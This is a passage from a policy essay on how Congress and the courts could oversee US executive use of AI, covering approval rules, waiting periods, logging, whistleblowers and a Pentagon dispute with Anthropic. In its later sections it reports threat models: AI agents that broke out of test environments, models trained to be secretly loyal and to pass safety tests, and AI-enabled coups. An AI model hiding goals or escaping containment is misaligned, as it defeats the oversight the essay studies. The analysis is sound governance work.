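Congress never had to decide on an application. The Pentagon renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, and in July the House repeated the limit under the new name, as the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows. That autumn Congress ended the programme's funding. Rosenzweig had predicted that the ban would end the programme, though it was already so unpopular that it might have ended anyway.

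The drafters foresaw that an agency might evade the ban by renaming the programme, so their definition included successor programmes and anything the Pentagon transferred to another agency. The Congressional Research Service (2006) later listed the programme as discontinued. But when Congress cut off funding, it let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and journalists reported that parts of the research had continued for the National Security Agency.

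O'Keefe's ban would apply to functions such as criminal investigation, so an agency could not escape it by changing a name. The exemptions are easier to abuse. An agency might call a year of live use a "test", or link several narrow tools that together do what the ban prohibits. One tool could match faces while another sorted bank records. O'Keefe considers defining "testing" a manageable drafting task. To address linked tools, Congress could cover components too, as the 2003 ban did, but it would have to avoid requiring a statute for every ordinary police database.

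### How many approvals Congress would face

The leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. If an agency always wanted to use the leading model in a system, and each change needed a statute, Congress would have to approve that system about seven times a year, and ten such systems would need more than 70 approvals a year. By comparison, Giroti cites an estimate by civil society groups that requiring Congress to approve major arms sales would mean about 60 votes a year, many of which it could combine.

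The time each approval takes is a bigger problem than the number of votes. The defence bill for 2027 was still unfinished after 280 days. In that time, five or six models could take the lead in turn, so a statute that named a particular model might approve one the agency no longer wanted.

O'Keefe suggests that Congress could approve in advance updates that maintain core functions, improve the user interface or strengthen cybersecurity, and prohibit adapting the system to riskier uses. He does not say whether replacing the underlying model would be allowed. A replacement ought to count as more than maintenance, because a new model may behave differently even if its users and purposes stay the same.

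Arms export law deals with a similar problem. If a weapon becomes more capable than the one Congress was told about, the president must report the upgrade at least 45 days before delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). An upgrade above a certain value counts as a new sale. For AI, a 45-day wait would last nearly as long as a typical model stays in the lead. Congress could instead let an agency replace a model once the new one had passed tests set out in the approval, and require the agency to send the results to the committees. Congress would then have to vote again only if the agency wanted approval for new purposes, data or kinds of user.

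Even this would slow some agencies down. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government is already falling behind the private sector in using AI. O'Keefe would limit the delay by leaving many agencies outside the ban.

He does not describe an exception for emergencies, and Congress would probably have to add one. Such an exception can easily be misused, as it has been in arms sales. In February 2025 the State Department declared an emergency to sell Israel about $676 million in munitions without the usual 15-day review, although deliveries were not due to begin until 2028. A 2021 House bill, the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act, would have ended a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress extended it. With a similar limit, an agency could use an unapproved AI system against an urgent threat but would need a vote of Congress to keep using it.

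### The Congressional AI Research Office

O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) to evaluate the applications. It would have separate majority and minority staffs and some shared, nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have a protected share. Staff with security clearances would examine classified systems on secure computers, where members of Congress could also try prototypes. CAIRO might run some tests itself but would rely heavily on tests run by others, so its staff would need to be able to recognise bad tests.

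The Office of Technology Assessment had no partisan staffs, and it had few defenders when Congress closed it. Each party might fight harder to keep experts it had chosen. But the two staffs might produce rival reports, and members might believe only their own party's. Committees already work with staffs divided by party, though, and the shared experts could at least settle basic facts, such as whether a supplier can alter a model after delivery.

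O'Keefe's ban would also help CAIRO get information, because a department would have to keep its system switched off until it answered CAIRO's questions. Today, a department that ignores a question from Congress's advisers usually loses nothing by waiting.

O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress may be a poor judge of complex technology, but argues that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He also notes that early Congresses decided even the daily rations of troops. Giroti argues that a proposed arms sale that cannot win a simple majority may be too controversial to go ahead. But an ordinary bill can need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators might block a system that most members supported.

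### Guaranteed votes and waiting periods

Congress could solve the filibuster problem with a fast-track procedure, which limits debate and guarantees a vote. The Senate already has one for resolutions against arms sales. If the committee doesn't report within ten days, a supporter can ask the full Senate to take the resolution away from it. Debate on the resolution can last at most ten hours, so a simple majority can pass it. The House rules for these resolutions are weaker because they provide no way around a committee that refuses to act.

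The Senate's procedure has produced quick votes. On 24 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the emergency exception for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against them after 27 days, and the House passed three of those resolutions after 54 days. Trump vetoed the three a week later, and an attempt to override the vetoes had failed by day 66. Congress can evidently take up a security dispute within two months, but under a disapproval rule its speed did not change the result. The main objection to a fast track is that it leaves little time for study. For AI deployments, CAIRO could do most of the study while the agency was still testing.

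Arms sales also have a waiting period of 15 days for NATO members and some other allies and 30 days for everyone else. Before that, the State Department gives the committees 20 to 40 days to raise concerns in private. It generally holds back a sale if a member objects, although the law doesn't require it to. Members have changed or delayed some sales this way without ever blocking one.

A 15-day wait could also apply before a department excludes a supplier. Such a wait would have given the committees time to notice that Hegseth had not discussed any alternatives in his letters about Anthropic. A department might object that a dangerous supplier could do harm during the wait. That objection is serious if the supplier has hidden malicious code in its product, but weak if the department plans to keep using the product for another 180 days.

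Agencies can avoid a waiting period by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. Giroti cites a count of 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that each fell below the reporting threshold but together were worth over $11 billion. Many were probably ordinary small orders, so the figure does not prove evasion, but it shows how much a threshold can leave out. Price would be an especially poor threshold for AI, because a cheap model can search millions of records. A rule based on what the system does would be harder to avoid.

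### Expiry dates and incident reports

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Section 702, the surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026, had one. Critics of such clauses point out that a fight over something else, such as an unpopular appointment, can end a useful security programme. Congress reduced that risk by letting existing approvals remain in force after a lapse, but this meant collection could continue for nine months. A wind-down of a month or two would be a better compromise.

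Powers tend to accumulate when they have no expiry date. Giroti counts 39 national emergencies still in force, some dating from the 1970s. The 2021 House bill would have required Congress to approve each one every year and ended them all after five years. AI approvals could expire sooner, since the tests they rely on would go out of date.

Between votes, Congress could learn about failures from incident reports. Pentagon contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. The surveillance court's rules require the government to correct its errors promptly, and the judges learned about the problems of 2009 and 2011 from the government's disclosures. After several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, O'Keefe's institute, called for mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate serious cases. She was discussing companies,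 but government agencies could have the same duty to report.

Security officials may fear that reports to Congress will leak. Congress already has a procedure for handling this risk with covert operations. Presidents have to tell the intelligence committees about the operations, but can restrict the most sensitive notices to eight congressional leaders. That lowers the risk of leaks, but those leaders may be unable to get technical advice on what they read. CAIRO's cleared staff could advise them if Congress gave the staff access.

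### Records of how agencies use AI

Congress would also need to know whether an agency was keeping to the terms of an approval. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI companies are badly placed to check this because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends several changes:

- agencies would log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records;
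- software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee;
- whistleblowers in national security agencies would have more freedom to talk to Congress;
- the Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI in those agencies.

Comprehensive logs would address a weakness in Section 702 oversight, where auditors can't count searches that agencies never recorded. Forethought also thinks AI is in principle easier to audit than people, because models create records automatically and write out their reasoning. The records are more useful than the written reasoning, which doesn't always reveal why a model acted.

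A complete log of an intelligence agency's AI use would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy. The agency could keep the log on its own classified network and give auditors access there, but the agency might then alter or withhold entries. If it sent a digital fingerprint of each entry to an outside body, auditors could detect later changes without the contents being revealed. Automatic flags would also fail if they raised so many false alarms that the people receiving them stopped checking.

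Forethought suggests three ways to make it harder for a government to use autonomous weapons against domestic opponents: limiting how much force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise an operation, and using technical controls on where the weapons work. It would put rules like these in the annual defence and intelligence bills. It also wants expiry dates and outside audits for any AI project the government runs itself.

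Forethought admits that some of its rules could slow adoption, and it takes foreign competition seriously as a reason to avoid delay. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Logging does this better than O'Keefe's approval rule, but a log can't stop an abusive deployment before it starts.

### Faster review in the courts

Congress can give courts a deadline, as it did for the surveillance court's rulings on Section 702 certifications. But rushed judges may rely too much on the government, and Justice Gorsuch complained about how little time he had for the TikTok case. Congress could instead put the tightest deadline on the government. If an agency had to file its reasons and evidence within a week of being sued, the judge would have more time to examine them.

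Direct appeal to the Supreme Court would save time by skipping the court of appeals. When the Court decided *Chadha*, a statute let parties appeal directly to it if a federal court struck down an Act of Congress in a case involving the government. Congress has since repealed that statute but still allows direct appeals in some disputes over congressional district maps. In the case about worldwide tariffs, the appeals stage took about three months of the 324 days, so direct appeal would have helped only modestly.

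Direct appeals also force the justices to take cases before other judges have worked through the arguments, and they don't make the justices decide faster. Chadha waited more than two years for the Supreme Court to rule after winning in the court of appeals in 1980. The Court can already bypass an appeals court in an urgent case, as it did in the steel mills case, so requiring it to do so would matter mainly when the justices preferred to wait.

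An automatic pause would protect a company while the courts considered its case. Federal procurement law already has one. If a losing bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office soon after a contract award, work on the contract normally stops until the office rules, which it must do within 100 days. The agency can override the pause if it finds that urgent circumstances require the work to continue, and the bidder can challenge that finding in court.

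A similar pause from 9 March, when Anthropic filed its petition in the D.C. Circuit, would have delayed the exclusion until 17 June. Hegseth would probably have overridden it, since he had already declared an urgent national security interest. But the judges could then have asked him early why an urgent threat could stay on military systems for up to 180 days. The pause would have ended before the court ruled in September, so it would work best with a deadline for the judges.

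A pause can also reward companies that sue only to gain time. Congress might therefore limit the pause to exclusions and exempt cases in which the agency shows evidence of actual sabotage. When people sue over a new surveillance system, preserving the status quo would mean keeping the system off until a judge had looked at it.

Judges would still need help with secret technical evidence. The US surveillance court has a pool of outside technical experts but seldom uses it. In Britain, a 2016 statute gave a standing panel of technology advisers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office includes the judges who review surveillance warrants. A similar panel could advise American courts in any case about classified AI systems.

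Agencies will object that each additional expert could leak. A small panel would limit that risk, and its members could get their clearances before any dispute began. The executive would still decide who was cleared, so it might keep out its critics. Congress could require the executive to give written reasons for each refusal and let a judge review them, although judges have traditionally given the executive wide discretion over clearances.

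## The argument that existing checks are enough once alerted

A sceptic can argue that the present system doesn't need approval rules, waiting periods or panels of experts. Courts can already halt an unlawful order, and Congress can already subpoena records, cut off money and pass laws. On this view, they have done little about how the executive uses AI companies because few judges have had a case and few legislators have had a reason to look, and they will act once there is a plaintiff or a scandal. The sceptic also argues that controls Congress invents in advance will probably guard against the wrong abuse and will slow down useful work in the meantime.

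Parts of the record fit this argument well. For example, Judge Lin took only 17 days to grant Anthropic an injunction. But it is hard to find anyone who has applied the whole argument to AI.

### Three essays that come close

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to making this argument. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will ignore superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) for a while and then take charge of it by 2027 or 2028. He compares this to the US response to Covid in spring 2020. He recalls that almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously in late February, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

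Aschenbrenner also trusts the government more than AI companies with such power. He calls this a "Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century defender of inherited institutions. He says that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

He doesn't claim that these checks would work on a secret AI project without further effort. He asks how they would work and says that scarcely anyone has tried to find out. In a footnote he warns against repeating the Manhattan Project, which he says the government hid from Congress and even from the vice president, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. (A few congressional leaders did learn about the atomic bomb in 1944, because the War Department needed their help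 to get the money.)

Despite its title, *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, argues for presidential power, with a weaker role for the courts than they have now, rather than for the adequacy of existing checks. It called on the president to use emergency powers to put government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, with the right to read every internal document about AI development. Congress would get the directors' reports and could override the order. But if the Supreme Court struck the order down, the essay says, a president in a true emergency could ignore the ruling, as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Roger Taney in 1861.

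Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* accepts that a crisis can break Congress's inertia but, unlike the sceptic, argues that Congress should act now. It recommends laws that spread authority and expertise beyond the executive, so that oversight still works when one part of the government fails. It argues that policies that depend on a cooperative executive don't last, and notes that Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI in his first week.

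The government's lawyers may be the clearest supporters of this argument. They told Judge Lin that Anthropic did not need a hearing before its designation because it could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists developed a better version of this argument without AI in mind. By the early 1980s, many of them thought Congress neglected oversight because it seldom inspected agencies' work. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress had sensibly preferred "fire-alarm" oversight to "police-patrol" oversight. In police-patrol oversight, a committee examines an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy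 from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols take up their time, much of it on conduct that none of their supporters minds, while a complaint points them to a problem that bothers someone and that they can take credit for fixing. The people who complain spend much of the time and money that oversight requires. Complaints also help when a statute is vague, because legislators may not know what they object to until they see an example.

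Later research suggests that Congress is more active than its reputation. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that it oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, although he also thinks that Congress is poorly designed for it. Elaine Kamarck, a scholar at Brookings, is less content. Congress still responds to scandals but has become less willing to go on patrol, she argues, according to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*

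A fire alarm can protect people only if:

1. someone outside the agency sees the conduct or its effects;
2. that person is willing to complain;
3. a judge or legislator responds before the harm becomes permanent.

Congress also has to create the procedures that let people raise an alarm. A factory owner, for example, can fight a pollution rule because statutes provide for public comments and lawsuits. McCubbins and Schwartz explained why legislators would want such procedures, but they did not show that existing ones would suit every later technology. Anyone relying on their theory still has to check whether such procedures exist for a particular use of AI.

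### Legal authority

The sceptic is mostly right that courts and Congress already have the powers they need. The Constitution doesn't mention congressional oversight, but its framers took the power for granted. They expected Congress to investigate officials much as the British House of Commons investigated ministers, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). Judge Lin set aside one of the designations applied to Anthropic without needing a statute about AI.

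But even judges who are alert to the problem cannot block executive actions that the law allows. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's other designation because two judges thought the statute was broad enough to cover it, and Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review.

Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes further uses of AI that would alarm many people and might well be lawful. Officials have never had enough staff to pursue every offender, so they have always had to choose. An AI system could identify everyone who had overstayed a visa and start a case against each of them. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences, so this would make the law much more severe without changing its text. The president could say that he was only doing what Congress had told him to.

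Rozenshtein also imagines an administration in a scandal flooding social media with AI-written messages tailored to each reader. He says the First Amendment would not constrain this because it does not restrict the government's own speech. He may be too pessimistic, since Congress's spending laws have long forbidden agencies to pay for publicity or propaganda that Congress has not authorised. In 2015 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule with a social media campaign for one of its own regulations. GAO could report the violation but had no power to punish anyone.

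### Who would complain

Anthropic was close to an ideal complainant. It knew what the government had done to it, could show the harm, and had the money and the will to sue a customer. Companies that consent to the government's terms have little reason to complain, and people seldom know when an agency uses a model on them.

Courts and legislatures often depend on the government's own employees to alert them. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that came to light because someone inside spoke up, among them the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An insider at an AI company may not have a safe way to do the same. As Asterisk points out, most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law, and few laws yet govern AI. An engineer who sees a model do something dangerous during testing may therefore have no clear protection. Even where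 protection exists, an unfriendly administration can stall the investigation.

The person who receives the complaint also needs a reason to believe it. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) disagreed both with scholars who equated delegation with abdication and with those who assumed that oversight was sufficient. Whether oversight works depends largely on whether legislators can learn from what they hear, which is easier when the speaker would be penalized for a false claim. The court gave weight to Anthropic's account of how the military installs Claude partly because a manager had given it under oath, and a senator who hears the same account from a lobbyist has less reason to believe it.

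Even a credible complaint needs a legislator who will take it up. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far more about the procedures of political control than about when individual legislators choose to intervene. Intervening takes staff time, and interest groups can save legislators some of it by doing research for those who already agree with them. An AI company can afford to fund such research, but two hundred people whom an agency's model has wrongly flagged as security risks probably can't, even if they manage to find each other.

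### Crises and late responses

Crises often prompt Congress to act, as the sceptic expects, but a frightened Congress tends to give the president more power. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both chambers passed an authorisation for the use of military force, which was still in effect more than two decades later.

The pandemic laws are not much better evidence, because they mostly gave the executive money to spend. Asterisk cites the American Rescue Plan Act and the 2021 infrastructure law as bipartisan action, but no Republican in either chamber voted for the American Rescue Plan.

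Congress and the courts have been much slower to restrain the executive than to empower it. From 1945 until 1975 the National Security Agency and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from American companies. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed the programme in 1975, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act three years later. The first prisoners arrived at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002, but the Supreme Court did not decide until June 2008 that they had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. Rozenshtein cites the Church Committee's reforms and the detention cases as proof that lawyers can check a president. They do prove it, but the people affected had waited 30 years in the first case and six in the second.

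O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI will make late responses even less useful. An executive that acts through AI systems could complete an action before a judge had time to issue an injunction. The people it harmed would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get, especially from the federal government.

Rozenshtein gives an example from cyberwarfare. At 3:47 one morning a foreign military AI probes the American power grid. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counter-attack, and within three minutes has disrupted the other country's air defences and power supply. An officer hears about it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from CNN.

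Congress has never approved individual shots, and nobody expects a judge to rule on the interception of a missile. In Rozenshtein's scenario, the check belongs earlier, when officials delegate authority to the system. They would write its instructions at human speed, and a congressional committee could examine them then if it knew they existed. Fast AI therefore makes early notice to Congress more important, which is a problem for an argument that relies on complaints after the event.

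### Party loyalty and the will to act

James Madison expected the branches of government to restrain each other because each would guard its own power. In a 2006 Harvard Law Review article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American politics had not worked that way since parties formed. The article challenged a view taught to schoolchildren, and scholars were debating it months before publication, according to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. In a 2007 lecture on the same theme, Pildes argued that the main competition in government is between parties rather than branches, according to the magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

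A member of Congress shares voters, donors and policies with a president of the same party, and usually gains nothing by embarrassing him. When the other party controls Congress, its members have strong reasons to investigate him. So the checks on a president can be strong or weak under the same Constitution, depending on who won the last election.

This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, and it will be tested in January, when a Democratic Congress faces a Republican president. Levinson and Pildes's theory predicts a burst of investigations into his dealings with AI companies, although members will know little more about AI than they did in December. If those investigations happen, they will suggest that Congress had mainly lacked the will to investigate. But they won't help the next time one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Rozenshtein observes that both parties want presidential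 power when they hold the office.

Party only partly explains when legislators and judges check the executive. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) studied oversight under unified government, when one party holds both branches, and found signs that committees also pursue their own policy aims when dealing with agencies. Judges' decisions are even harder to predict by party. Democratic presidents appointed only three of the Supreme Court's justices, so at least three Republican appointees joined the six-vote majority against Trump's tariffs. Judge Henderson, who sided with Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, is also a Republican appointee. Judges hold back more often out of deference on national security than out of party loyalty, and that deference benefits presidents of either party.

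A legislature can make oversight less dependent on the majority. Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. A similar rule in the House would have let Democrats open an inquiry into Anthropic's designation in March 2026, though they would also have needed subpoena power to learn much from it.

### How AI could weaken the checks

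These weaknesses all predate AI, but Rozenshtein argues that AI will make them worse by changing the executive itself. According to the theory of the unitary executive, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved a long way towards this view, but no president has come close to controlling the executive branch's nearly three million employees. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

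An AI model could change that, because officials could train it on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to compare every memo and draft rule with his views. It could even produce a presidential opinion on wetland permits, which he may never have thought about. Rozenshtein calls this a "unitary artificial executive". He sees an early sign of it in the "Fork in the Road" email of January 2025, which offered federal employees deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort their replies.

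Using AI to sort replies to an email is far from using it to guide every government decision, but a move in that direction could weaken fire alarms, because many of them depend on employees who disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues expect builders to design government AI systems to keep secrets, and think officials may therefore give those systems the most controversial work. An AI agent could also act online without revealing that it works for the government. If it hacked a rival politician, the victim might not know whom to sue.

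Some people would still have to build and run such systems, and any of them might disclose how the systems are used. But the executive would need loyalty from only a few engineers instead of thousands of clerks, which is easier to secure.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most extreme danger, a coup. A head of state whose military relied on AI systems loyal to him alone would need far fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. Alternatively, the leaders of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, pass its safety tests and build the same loyalty into its successors. A few people might also gain exclusive access to AI that surpassed human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

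Forethought thinks company leaders are the most likely source of secret loyalties. This makes the Pentagon's general worry about hidden behaviour in a supplier's models more reasonable than its case against Anthropic, in which it offered no evidence of tampering. But Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single one can compromise all of it, and a department that excludes a supplier over a contract term has one fewer to choose from.

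Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries more about a gradual loss of control than a sudden coup. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that elections and courts might formally continue after they had stopped mattering. She takes seriously the objection that almost everyone would lose from this and so would resist. She answers that people may not notice in time, may be distracted by a war or mass unemployment, or may not mind because they are getting richer.

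*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" that began with the railways. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow what the experts are doing. American law has mostly responded by demanding records and reasons, which judges can check without deciding whether the agency was right. During deliberations over the Chevron case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who defers for that reason can't do much with a complaint about the agency, even after receiving it.

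### What has happened and what people predict

The evidence for these claims varies widely. Caputo cites the government's inventory of its AI uses, while Rozenshtein and Forethought draw on both existing systems and scenarios.

| Concern | Observed so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies depend on AI | They reported 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" | AI does most of a department's work |
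| The president controls every decision | A model sorted employees' replies to one mass email | A model of his views screens all the government's work |
| AI acts too fast to review | Automated systems block over a billion suspicious connection requests a year | AI launches counter-attacks before any person decides |
| AI has secret loyalties | Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals | Military AI secretly serves one person |
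| Officials have AI that others lack | In June 2026 the administration had Mythos while the public did not | A small group uses exclusive access to seize power |

Nothing in the middle column shows that a court or legislature failed because an AI system obeyed an order that a person would have refused. In the known cases from 2025 and 2026, the checks failed for older reasons such as deference, secrecy and party loyalty. Forethought says its three dangers all depend on AI far more advanced than any that existed in April 2025, and Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

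AI has kept improving since both of them wrote or spoke, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. The sceptic and Forethought disagree mostly about when Congress should start legislating. If Congress can respond within a year of the first serious abuse, it would do better to wait and write rules that fit the facts. But if that abuse could also leave the people who would respond unable to act, Congress has to act beforehand, based on a forecast. The choice is easier for measures that impose little burden, such as keeping logs, than for a ban that would stop agencies from using helpful systems.

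### AI for judges and legislators

One reply to the structural objection is that AI can help the overseers too. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* says AI enhances the power of the judges, legislators and agencies that use it. *Liberty by Design* argues that passing laws won't be enough against an executive with superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts should use AI to expand their oversight while people stay in charge. Hadshar also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best models.

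The existing examples are modest. Schneier on Security mentions large online consultations in Europe, public discussion tools that the Scottish Parliament is funding, and a Japanese party's apps for engaging voters. These projects help legislators hear from citizens, which is a different task from finding out what a defence ministry is doing with a model.

AI would probably help overseers most with reading. Caputo thinks they could use it to query huge administrative records and find the assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on. A committee with 200,000 pages of procurement files could search them in days. But it would still have to get the files, and the most important document in the California case, Michael's memo about Anthropic, was four pages long.

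Judges also need to trust the AI's output. In October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors, which the judges had to withdraw. Models have improved since then, but an error in a ruling on a secret weapons programme would be harder to catch, because fewer people could read it. Courts would also be buying their models from companies that might appear before them.

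O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether better tools should change how much judges defer to agencies. If AI gave a court expertise comparable to an agency's, one of the main reasons for deference would weaken. Caputo offers a more practical rule for agencies' own use of AI, which he calls "deference to audit". An agency would record each system's purpose, tests and updates in a dossier, and judges would defer to the agency if it had audited the system properly. The agency would need a new round of procedure only when an update effectively changed the rule the system applied.

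The same idea could be useful when an agency judges a supplier's AI. A court could give the Pentagon more deference if it had tested Claude for the danger it feared than if it had relied on a negotiator's memo. This approach probably would not have changed the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but it would give officials a reason to run the tests before they act.

### Slower government and captured watchdogs

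The sceptic is right that new controls have drawbacks. Caputo calls the accumulated burden of procedure a "scrutability tax". The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble although the statute requires only a "concise general statement". Each requirement had a reason, but together they made the agency's work slower and harder to follow. If Congress required a new report for every AI system, the result might be the same.

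Despite his warnings, Rozenshtein thinks AI could make government faster, fairer and better at getting people to comply with the law. Asterisk concedes that spreading authority can delay a future administration with good policies. Friedman (2026), who opposes AI regulation, says in *Freedom First* that urgent calls for new rules nearly always benefit organisations large enough to bear them. He is writing about rules for the private use of AI, but expensive approval requirements for government systems could likewise leave only two or three companies able to supply them. An administration would then have fewer suppliers to persuade or threaten.

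The new watchdogs might not stay independent either. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI but warns that the agencies it oversees might capture it. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

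Congress can reduce this danger by ensuring that a complaint doesn't depend on a single official. Asterisk recommends the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe to be AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a bad decision before then, but it would have to put its position on the record.

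The bill would cost little, would hardly slow any agency down, and would follow McCubbins and Schwartz's logic better than doing nothing would. It would help least with classified work. Anthropic's engineers could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so they would have had nothing to report.
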